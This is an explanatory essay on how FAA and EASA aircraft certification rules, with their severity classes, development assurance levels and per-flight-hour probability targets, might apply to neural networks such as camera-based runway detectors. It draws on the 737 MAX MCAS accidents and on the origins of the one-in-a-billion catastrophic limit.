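# Aircraft failure classes and probability targets applied to neural networks

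## Background: random failures, design errors and learned behavior

Before a new type of transport airplane can carry passengers, a government authority must find that its design meets the safety regulations. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The main U.S. rule for onboard equipment and systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Under this rule, a manufacturer works out what harm could follow if each system failed or behaved incorrectly. It assigns each failure condition to one of five severity classes (no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic) and shows that more harmful conditions are rarer. The guidance allows catastrophic conditions an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

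Engineers now propose to build neural networks into such systems. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a camera system that recognizes "No Entry" signs on an airfield and warns the crew before the aircraft taxis past them. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a pump or a relay by running enough of them for enough hours. It is much less clear what a failure rate would be for a neural network, or how a manufacturer could show that it is low enough. Part of this difficulty is older than neural networks, because certification does not give ordinary software a failure rate either.

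### Failures and errors

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on section 25.1309, distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, such as a leaking seal, a stuck relay or a burned-out chip. An error is a mistake by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic, or a developer who gets a requirement, a design or its implementation wrong. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

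Engineers can describe failures of physical parts statistically. Nobody can predict when one valve will stick, but a thousand valves of the same make stick at a fairly steady rate. Engineers enter such rates in a fault tree, a logic diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. If either of two causes is enough to produce the failure, its probability is approximately the sum of their probabilities when both are small. If both causes must occur together, their probabilities are multiplied, provided that the causes are independent. Two independent channels that each fail on one flight in ten thousand therefore fail together on one flight in a hundred million, which is why aircraft carry so much duplicated equipment. Designers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic.

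Unlike a random failure, a coding error is present in every copy of the program from the day of delivery. It is not caused by wear, and it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return. A second computer running the same program therefore gives no protection against it. DASA, the Australian military's aviation safety authority, states in its manual that because software fails consistently under the same inputs, its risks cannot be expressed as likelihoods, and assessors should work from the worst credible consequence instead.

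Engineers traditionally dealt with errors by testing everything, and the FAA still accepts this approach for simple systems with few functions. For integrated or complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. For example, a program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 580,000 years.

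For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have more severe effects, but it does not produce a probability. The FAA treats mistakes by crews and mechanics similarly, and considers it infeasible at present to quantify them.

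### The standards and the assurance levels

Developers follow four industry documents. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers development from the whole aircraft down to its systems. It includes validation, which establishes that the requirements are the right ones, and verification, which establishes that the finished design meets them. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment that runs alongside development. It includes the fault tree and the functional hazard assessment, a systematic review that lists each function's failure conditions and gives each a severity class. RTCA, an American body that writes avionics standards, publishes the other two documents, DO-178C (December 2011) for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.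 The FAA recognizes all four in its circulars as acceptable ways to comply with its regulations, but they are not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains how the documents fit together. Safety engineers analyze systems and then subsystems until they reach components, such as software, whose internals they no longer analyze. For those components they write requirements and demand a correct implementation. Work under DO-178C therefore checks whether the code meets its requirements, while the safety of the requirements themselves is assessed at the levels above. DO-254 has the same role for complex electronics, so a programmable chip has both a failure rate for the physical device and an assurance level for the logic that designers put into it.

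The development assurance level is a grade from A to E that follows from the severity of the failure conditions to which a function or item could contribute. It determines how many objectives the developers must satisfy, an objective being a requirement such as "test cases cover every high-level requirement". Rushby gives the counts for DO-178B, the edition of 1992:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B |
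|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 |
| C | Major | 57 |
| D | Minor | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | none |

DO-178C kept the five levels but changed their lists of objectives. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), an aid for the agency's engineers, Level D lost three objectives on detailed design and source code, while other parts of the lists grew. The levels also differ in independence, the requirement that someone outside the development team check certain objectives. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) points out that assessors cannot observe safety and reliability directly, so they use traceability between requirements and source code, and predictable use of computing resources, as stand-ins.

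One Level A objective, for example, requires testers to derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure whether each condition in each branching decision in the code has independently changed the outcome. Rushby sees three purposes in this. It tests the code thoroughly. It forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, because otherwise the tests would not reach every branch. It also reveals code that no test reaches, so that developers can find out why it is there.

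### Why software gets no failure rate

According to DO-178C, the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", which is a reason not to read the levels as failure rates. Lohn (2020) quotes this sentence in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, but also prints a table that matches each level to a rate, with 10⁻⁹ per hour for A, 10⁻⁷ for B and so on down. He offers the table as a rough guide for AI designers and admits that it does the standards a disservice.

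DO-178C has a short section on software reliability models, which are statistical methods that predict failure rates from data such as how quickly testers find defects. NASA's C. Michael Holloway quoted it alongside the 1992 edition's version in a mailing-list post, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015). Both editions decline to give guidance because the available methods "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The 1992 edition also said that its drafters had hoped to develop numerical requirements for the errors left after verification but had found no method good enough. It still allowed an applicant to propose a reliability model, with a rationale and the authority's agreement.

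The 2011 text omits both the hope and the permission, and Holloway thinks one could reasonably infer that acceptance of such models had fallen. The FAA's comparison tool marks the section "No Change", although the wording did change. The label may be closer to the truth about practice, since the section is still under the heading "Alternative Methods" and applicants may make an explicit case for an alternative method.

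The drafters' reason was that nobody had a trustworthy way to establish a likelihood of software failure. DASA goes further and claims that such a likelihood makes no sense.

The severity classes come with tolerable rates of occurrence, but the objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels have more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear how more evidence of correctness supports a lower rate of failure. His answer draws on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others on software reliability. It treats assurance as support for the claim that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. More assurance makes perfection more probable. Since perfect software never fails, the probability of failure equals the probability that the software is imperfect, multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect.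 Extra objectives reduce the first factor. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a subjective judgment of the probability of perfection, and the argument does not appear in the standard.

The accident record gives it some support. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, and *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) reports the same for hull losses, with over 22,000 certified jets in service. Both predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements called for, but the requirements were wrong, and Rushby attributes most software errors to faulty requirements. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* also reports that there is no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A work achieves, or of any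 difference between the levels. One comparison of Level A with Level B code found no significant difference in the anomalies detected by static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it). The process as a whole has a good record, but nobody has shown that moving up one level reduces failures a hundredfold.

The lack of a failure rate for software also causes trouble in fault trees that include both software and hardware. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives an example in which a software component and a mechanical item back each other up, and the system fails if both fail or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical item has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. A common workaround is to give the software an implausibly low rate, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the total and engineers try to improve the third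 part first. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails together at 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as the third part, and they should have worked on the pair instead.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes them through layers of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds, and returns other numbers, such as a score for "sign" and a score for "no sign". A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labeled with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to those answers.

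Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) for a largely French working group from the aerospace, rail and car industries. They say a main difference between machine learning and ordinary software is that data, not instructions, determine what the component does. They consider only networks whose training ends, and whose weights are therefore frozen, before the system enters service. They regard this restriction as a reasonable first step toward certification.

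They also describe machine learning as fundamentally stochastic, whereas Pai describes a frozen network as deterministic. These descriptions apply to different stages. Training involves chance, mainly in which examples the developers happened to collect, but once the weights are frozen, the same input always gives the same output.

Some of those outputs will be wrong, and Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error. Approximation error occurs because the best function that the chosen network design can express may still differ from the true one. Estimation error, also called generalization error, occurs because the training examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best is not the one that fits all inputs best. Optimization error occurs because the training algorithm may stop before it finds the weights that give the best available fit. In machine learning, "error"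 means a distance from the right answer. The FAA uses the word for a developer's mistake, which none of these three sources requires.

Imagine every image that the airfield camera could ever deliver as a point in an enormous space. For each point the frozen network's answer is either right or wrong, and it stays that way. The wrong answers occupy fixed regions. Pai calls this behavior systematic, and he shows how a probability arises from it all the same:

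Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The term 1(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Only Pr(x) involves chance, and it depends on the network's surroundings, so the failure probability depends on both the network and where it is used. Suppose a network misses every sign with a low sun behind it and makes no other errors. With the same weights, its failure probability per image is 10⁻⁴ at an airport where one sign image in 10,000 is like that and 10⁻² at an airport where one in 100 is.

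The same formula would fit an ordinary program with a bug, so determinism does not distinguish the network from the program. They differ in what developers can do about the input regions where the output is wrong. A bug violates a requirement, and a reviewer can trace it to a line of code and have it corrected. For the sign detector, the true function from images to answers is usually unknown, as Pai notes of such models generally, so there is no complete specification to check against. Nor does each behavior have its own line of code. The network runs the same arithmetic for nearly every image, so a test that exercises all of the code may reveal little about which images the network gets wrong.

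This does not rule out the assurance process altogether. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned component can satisfy the objectives of Level D, despite major incompatibilities with traditional software development. But Level D has few objectives and covers only minor failure conditions. At higher levels, the argument from possible perfection fails for a network that has already given wrong answers in testing.

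Neural networks give wrong answers often enough for the errors to be counted, which is rarely true of finished flight software. Lohn observed that in 2020 the leading image classifiers were wrong on more than one image in a hundred, even on images much like their training data. He calculated that, if every wrong answer counted as a failure, a classifier processing ten images per second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach one failure in a thousand hours, the least strict rate in his table for aviation.

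Pai expects regulators to ask for both an assurance level for the learned component and a share of the numerical target, which until now only hardware has received. It is an open question whether the input regions where a network gives wrong outputs should be counted in the fault tree, like failures of pumps and relays, or treated like software bugs, which disciplined development is meant to find and remove.

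## Classifying what a wrong output can do to the aircraft

Engineers first have to work out what harm a network's wrong outputs could do, whether they treat those outputs as failures or as bugs. They do this in the functional hazard assessment, which starts early in the design, sometimes before anyone has decided whether a function will use a neural network. The resulting severity class sets the probability target and the development assurance level.

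### From functions to failure conditions

Engineers list the airplane's functions, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the crew their altitude, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The FAA wants this done for the airplane as a whole, regardless of how the functions are built, and again for each system, based on its design. Losing every altitude display is a failure condition of the airplane. Engineers have to look at a particular display's design to find out that it can freeze at its last value. They also check for equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as a pressure bottle that could burst.

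The answers come from service experience, the judgment of engineers and pilots, and reasoning about each function separately. The team also has to consider functions together. An airplane that loses either reverse thrust or its wheel brakes can still use the other to slow down, but losing both on a short runway is much worse. Such combinations matter most when several functions share one computer or one sensor. The team updates the assessment as the design develops, and the FAA advises manufacturers to discuss it with the authority early.

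### The five severity classes

The FAA classifies failures by their effects on the airplane, the flight crew, and passengers and other people. For each class above minor, the allowed probability is about a hundred times lower than for the class below it.

| Class | Airplane | Flight crew | Passengers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or operation | No extra workload | Inconvenience |
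| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or capabilities | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | Physical discomfort |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or capabilities | Discomfort, significantly more work or reduced efficiency | Physical distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins or capabilities | Distress or overload, so that nobody can rely on the crew to work accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people |
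| Catastrophic | Normally destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths |

Any one of these effects is enough to put a failure condition in a class. A failure that hurts nobody and leaves the airplane intact is still hazardous if it overloads the crew so much that they may make serious mistakes. For a hazardous condition, the manufacturer should also show that the crew and the airplane have enough capability left to keep the condition from becoming catastrophic. A condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing is normally catastrophic.

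"Slight", "significant" and "large" have no numerical definitions, but for deaths the FAA takes "multiple" to mean two or more. In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rule, a "small number" of fatal injuries means one.

### What raises or lowers a class

The same malfunction can belong in different classes depending on when it happens and under what conditions. The FAA uses the term "intensifying factors" for circumstances that make the outcome worse, such as bad weather, smoke in the cockpit, a long flight to the nearest airport, and the phase of flight. For example, pilots have minutes to respond if the autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude, but only seconds if it disconnects just above the runway. A team only has to consider combinations of factors that it expects to occur together.

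Alleviating factors make the outcome of a failure less severe. For example, another system that the failure doesn't affect may perform the same function, or the crew may notice the problem and deal with it. However, the FAA warns manufacturers not to use crew action as a substitute for good design.

A manufacturer that relies on the crew has to verify that the cockpit gives the indication, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. It should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review these points, and complex cases may need a simulator or a flight test.

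If the indications are recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume the crew corrects the problem successfully. The analysis assigns no probability to crew error, so it gives this credit either in full or not at all, and the calculation would omit even a one-in-a-hundred chance that a crew responds wrongly.

### A runway detector in two uses

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative hazard table for an aircraft that uses cameras to land. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous flight. The table classifies "runway not detected" as major and allows it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, rather than per flight hour. In their design, the network does not operate the flight controls, and conventional systems limit and monitor its output. The table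 classifies failures of some other functions as much more severe. For example, an erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic.

A runway detector can fail in more ways than missing the runway. Suppose a network receives camera images and returns the position of the runway's corners, and a computer uses them to calculate the airplane's position relative to the runway. In one design, a display draws the runway's outline for a pilot who flies the approach with other instruments and must see the runway before landing. In another, the autopilot follows the calculated position down to touchdown, and no other system checks it. The classes below apply the FAA's definitions to these two invented designs and do not come from an approved assessment.

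| Wrong output | As advice to a pilot | As input to automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of output: the detector stops and the system reports it | Minor. The outline disappears and the pilot continues without it. | Major while the crew has time to take over and climb away. Hazardous or catastrophic just before touchdown. |
| Missed detection: the runway is in view, but the network reports none | Minor. The pilot can see the runway. | Major if the system abandons the approach, because the crew has significantly more to do. |
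| False detection: the network reports a runway where there is a taxiway or a road | Major. The pilot has to recognize and reject the outline at a busy time. | Catastrophic. The airplane may land on an occupied taxiway. |
| Misleading position: the network finds the right runway but puts it in the wrong place | Major if the pilot can easily check it against other instruments. Hazardous in poor visibility, when the error is harder to notice. | Catastrophic. The airplane may touch down beside the runway or short of it. |

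Loss of output and missed detection look alike, except that the equipment still appears healthy after a missed detection. The effects are much the same if the landing system abandons the approach in both cases. But if the system keeps using the last position it calculated, a missed detection leads to a misleading position, and the failure class rises from major to catastrophic.

A misleading position is the hardest of the four to detect, because the outline has a sensible shape and moves smoothly from one image to the next. On a typical 3-degree descent, a position 20 meters too high makes the autopilot aim about 380 meters short of the intended touchdown point. An error of that size might displace the outline only slightly in the image.

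The class ranges from minor to catastrophic between the two designs, even if the network has the same weights and makes the same mistake in both. Engineers therefore classify the use of a function, not the technology behind it. A radio receiver that gave the autopilot the same wrong position at the same moment would have the same class. The class also doesn't depend on whether a regulation requires the system. The FAA notes that position lights, which are mandatory, may have only minor failure conditions, while an optional autopilot can have catastrophic ones.

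The technology affects which failure conditions the team must consider. A receiver that follows a radio beam has no obvious equivalent of mistaking a road for a runway, so a team that replaces it with a camera and a neural network must go through the list again.

Much of this classification is a matter of judgment. Two experienced pilots could disagree about whether rejecting a false outline late in an approach is slightly or significantly more work. When the effects are complex, the FAA says the class may need support from tests or simulation. A manufacturer can also get a lower class by using the network only for advice, but that class is justified only if the pilot notices when the advice is wrong. Durand and colleagues note that EASA's guidance on machine learning also started with functions that assist people.

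### The 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, contained no machine learning. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When a sensor's reading of the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

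Two official investigations established how Boeing had classified an unwanted activation. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, reported on Lion Air flight 610 in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

In late 2012 Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activations with pilots in a simulator. In one case MCAS moved the stabilizer by its full limit of 0.6 degrees, and in another it acted for the equivalent of three seconds. Boeing classified both as major in normal flight. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds to improve the airplane's behavior near a stall. According to KNKT, Boeing rated the larger movement at low speed as minor after a simulator evaluation. The overall class remained major because the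 high-speed case, where the limit had hardly changed, still determined it.

Boeing gave the investigators three reasons for choosing "major". Pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. They could return to level flight by pulling on the column or using the trim switches. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer, a known failure with its own procedure, which includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. FAA guidance at the time supported this reasoning by allowing manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces.

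In the simulator, however, Boeing had moved the stabilizer directly instead of giving MCAS a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the false reading triggered MCAS but also activated the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and produced alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The NTSB found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how pilots would respond to MCAS while these other warnings were active. Another alert, for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, did not work on Lion Air's aircraft. KNKT found that the software provided it only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

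The NTSB found that none of the three crews that encountered the problem responded as Boeing had assumed. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit eventually switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. On October 29, 2018, a different crew in the same aircraft countered more than 20 activations with the trim switches before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, but the flight data suggest it was on again shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

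Boeing had also assumed that pilots would not need exceptional strength. KNKT reports that the force on the Lion Air control column reached 103 pounds while the aircraft was still descending. The certification limit is 75 pounds for a pilot pulling briefly with both hands.

The "major" class also reduced the analysis Boeing had to do. AirInsight, an aviation news site, reported KNKT's finding that only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required a fault tree and a failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the consequences of each possible fault. The reasoning was partly circular. Boeing did not have to trace the causes of an unwanted activation in detail because it had classified the condition as major, but that classification rested partly on simulator tests that had left out the other effects of the most important cause. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic,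 the rule against catastrophic single failures would also have prevented MCAS from depending on one sensor.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the stabilizer motor off for the rest of the flight. Boeing's later redesign relied less on the crew than this procedure did. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA deputy administrator told Congress that the redesigned MCAS would use both sensors, would not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved.

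The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers recheck every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement of the flight controls. The manufacturers would have to consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure. The NTSB also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. In its 2024 circular, the FAA cites section 115 of the act as an instruction to emphasize that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. Much of the accompanying rule change had older origins, and the FAA justified its 2022 proposal largely by the danger of undetected faults, such as the one that contributed to a Lauda Air crash in 1991, and by the need for one standard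 across increasingly integrated systems.

The 2024 circular still allows a manufacturer to assume that the crew will act correctly if the indications are recognizable and the workload is manageable. A team that classifies an advisory runway detector's mistakes as minor or major relies on the same assumption. To test that assumption properly, the team would have to reproduce the cause of a mistake, such as a low sun behind the runway, rather than just draw the runway outline in the wrong place, because the glare that misleads the network would also be in the pilot's eyes.

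## The probability targets: origin, meaning and calculation

A failure condition's severity class determines how often the condition may occur. Section 25.1309 gives the limits in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable". The FAA's 2024 circular gives the corresponding numbers as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Severity class | Allowed frequency | What the term means | Average probability per flight hour |
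|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No requirement | | None |
| Minor | Probable | Likely at least once in the life of each airplane | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Remote | Unlikely on any one airplane, but possible several times across a number of airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Unlikely on any one airplane, but possible a few times across all airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
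| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the whole life of all airplanes of the type | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The phrase "on the order of" allows some margin because data on component failures are rarely precise enough for an accurate estimate. The FAA can accept twice the stated value for a major condition and three times the value for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ may therefore count as extremely improbable, and the agency may accept higher values in individual cases.

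Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA considers normal industry practice sufficient to meet the limit. They can often use service history or a qualitative review to show that a major condition is remote. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA usually expects a numerical analysis as well as a qualitative one. It makes exceptions for systems that closely resemble ones already in service, but the first neural network in a given role is very unlikely to qualify.

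### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit goes back to the certification of Concorde. In an appendix on the history of the targets, the FAA traces it to British regulators, who in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

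The Concorde standard applied this limit of 10⁻⁷ to all catastrophic failure conditions together and gave no number for any one of them. Adding up every hazard on the airplane proved onerous, however. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred catastrophic conditions was assumed for convenience, and the limit now applies to each condition separately. An airplane with a thousand catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer one catastrophe per million hours from its systems alone. The British regulators started from that same rate for all causes combined. A team that splits one broad failure condition into two narrow ones also doubles the total probability it is allowed.

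Other accounts also reach 10⁻⁹, but from a different starting point. The aviation magazine Vertical starts with the 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours. It takes a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and tightens it to 10⁻⁷ on the grounds that new aircraft should be safer. Both routes end at 10⁻⁹ partly because of rounding.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because airplanes designed with them have been acceptably safe in service. This safety record is good evidence for the whole method, which also includes duplicated equipment and engineering judgment, but it does not show that 10⁻⁹ is the right number or how much the number contributed to safety.

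Numbers first appeared in American guidance in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982). The agency called them goals and used only two boundaries, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Failure conditions that were serious but not catastrophic had to be "improbable", which covered the four orders of magnitude in between, and the manufacturer had to agree on a suitable value with the FAA. The FAA still had no separate hazardous class in its 1988 revision, although it asked for lower probabilities for the more severe major conditions. European regulators had kept that class from the British rules, and the FAA added it in 2024.

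### Easier targets for small aircraft

Small airplanes crash more often than airliners, so the same reasoning gives them looser limits. The FAA's circular for small airplanes, AC 23.1309-1E (2011), starts from about one fatal accident per ten thousand flight hours for light single-engine airplanes in poor visibility. It again attributes a tenth of these accidents to systems, but assumes only ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each.

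That limit applies to airplanes with a single piston engine that weigh up to 6,000 pounds. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for other airplanes up to that weight, 10⁻⁸ for heavier ones and 10⁻⁹ for commuter airplanes. A runway detector with a failure rate a thousand times the airliner limit could therefore meet the limit for catastrophic failures in a light airplane with one piston engine.

Small aircraft do not always get a looser limit. Vertical reports that EASA applies the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft in its "Enhanced" category, which will carry passengers over congested areas.

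### Calculating the average probability per flight hour

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers expect a failure condition to occur in the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice engineers work from an average flight, in four steps:

1. They estimate how long the average flight lasts and how much of it each phase takes, such as climb, cruise and landing.
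2. They calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on such a flight, usually with a fault tree.
3. They average this probability over many flights, because a part that has failed unnoticed can stay failed from one flight to the next.
4. They divide the result by the length of the average flight in hours.

The second step requires a failure rate for each component. Engineers use the steady rate that a component shows after early defects have come to light and before it begins to wear out. If that rate is λ failures per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

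P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds when λt is small.

In one of the FAA's examples, a failure condition occurs only if two parts both fail on the same flight. The parts fail at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, so their failure probabilities on a 2.5-hour flight are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, and dividing by 2.5 gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour.

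The hourly figure still depends on the length of the flight. On a ten-hour flight each part would be four times as likely to fail, so both would fail on sixteen times as many flights, which is four times as often per hour. For airplanes that fly far from any diversion airport, the FAA wants the calculation to consider the longest flight and the longest diversion instead of the average.

### Risks confined to one phase of flight

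The FAA applies the limit per flight to conditions that matter only in one phase, such as landing. It converts the result to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. A landing system can cause harm only during a small part of each flight, so averaging its risk over the whole flight would make it look safer on long flights even though the landing was no safer.

Suppose an automatic landing system guides the airplane to the wrong place on 4 in a billion landings, and the average flight lasts five hours. Averaged over the flight, the probability is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the catastrophic limit. Under the FAA's rule, it is 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high even with the factor of three.

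Dividing by one hour is a convention. In 1988 the FAA instead wanted the acceptable probability to reflect the actual duration of the operation. If the critical part of a landing lasts three minutes, a literal reading of that guidance allows 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per landing, which is twenty times stricter than today's limit.

A limit per landing is also easier to work with for the runway detector in the previous section, because the network is used once per landing. Durand and colleagues also gave their limit per approach in their illustrative hazard table, but their 10⁻⁴ for a major condition is ten times looser than the transport-airplane limit, which converts to 10⁻⁵ per approach.

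### Counting the weather

Some failure conditions are dangerous only in certain weather. The FAA restricts when a manufacturer can multiply the probability of such a failure by the probability of the weather. If the airplane is designed to handle a condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the analysis should usually assume that the condition is present. An automatic landing system for fog must therefore meet its probability target on the assumption that every landing is in fog.

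The FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use for some random conditions without further justification. For example, a crosswind above 20 knots during takeoff or landing has a probability of 10⁻² per flight in older guidance and 3 × 10⁻³ in a later study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Some listed conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C, have no accepted figure. Manufacturers must justify any probability below 1 for these with statistically valid data or service experience.

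The list has no entry for a low sun behind the runway. If a neural network makes most of its mistakes in glare, the manufacturer would have to either collect data on how often airplanes land in glare and agree on a figure with the authority, or assume that glare is always present. It would also have to multiply the probability of glare by the network's failure rate in glare rather than by its average failure rate, because glare causes the failures.

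### One failure condition across a fleet

An hourly probability of one in a billion is easier to picture when applied to a fleet. Suppose a successful type has 5,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Each airplane flies 75,000 hours, and the fleet flies 3.75 × 10⁸ hours. The table gives the expected number of occurrences over those fleet hours for one failure condition whose probability is exactly at its limit.

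| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Expected per airplane | Expected across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 75 | 375,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 3,750 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0075 | About 38 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000075 | About 0.4 |

If the events are independent, an expected number of 0.375 means a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe from this condition during the life of the fleet. At 3 × 10⁻⁹, which the FAA may still accept as "on the order of" the limit, the chance is 68%. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the definition of "extremely improbable", under which nobody expects the event to happen at all. Likewise, 38 hazardous events are more than "a few".

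For a large fleet, then, the verbal definitions are stricter than the numerical targets. The FAA warns manufacturers not to apply the numbers independently of the definitions. Meeting the numbers provides only part of the evidence for compliance, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

If each of the hundred catastrophic conditions in the British derivation occurred as often as its limit allows, this fleet would have about 38 catastrophes in 25 years, or three every two years. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Manufacturers have to do much better than the limit on most conditions for the total to be tolerable.

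### What a low probability cannot excuse

The regulation requires catastrophic conditions to be extremely improbable and separately requires that no single failure cause them, however unlikely that failure is. The British regulators followed the same principle, and their limit of 10⁻⁹ did not apply to conditions that a single failure could produce.

The FAA allows a narrow exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to justify this exception. In 1988 the FAA added that even extensive evidence from years of service without the failure "can never be enough".

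The FAA generally does not accept a design in which a single failure combined with an environmental condition causes a catastrophe, unless the condition is extremely remote or outside the normal flight envelope. A low sun behind the runway is far too common to qualify for either exception.

The automatic landing design in which nothing checks the network's output is therefore unacceptable if a wrong runway position counts as a failure, even if someone could prove that the network gives a wrong position only once in a trillion landings. A second copy of the same network would not solve the problem, because the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Classifying the wrong position as a development error instead would not help either, because manufacturers also have to assess errors that could make several parts fail together.

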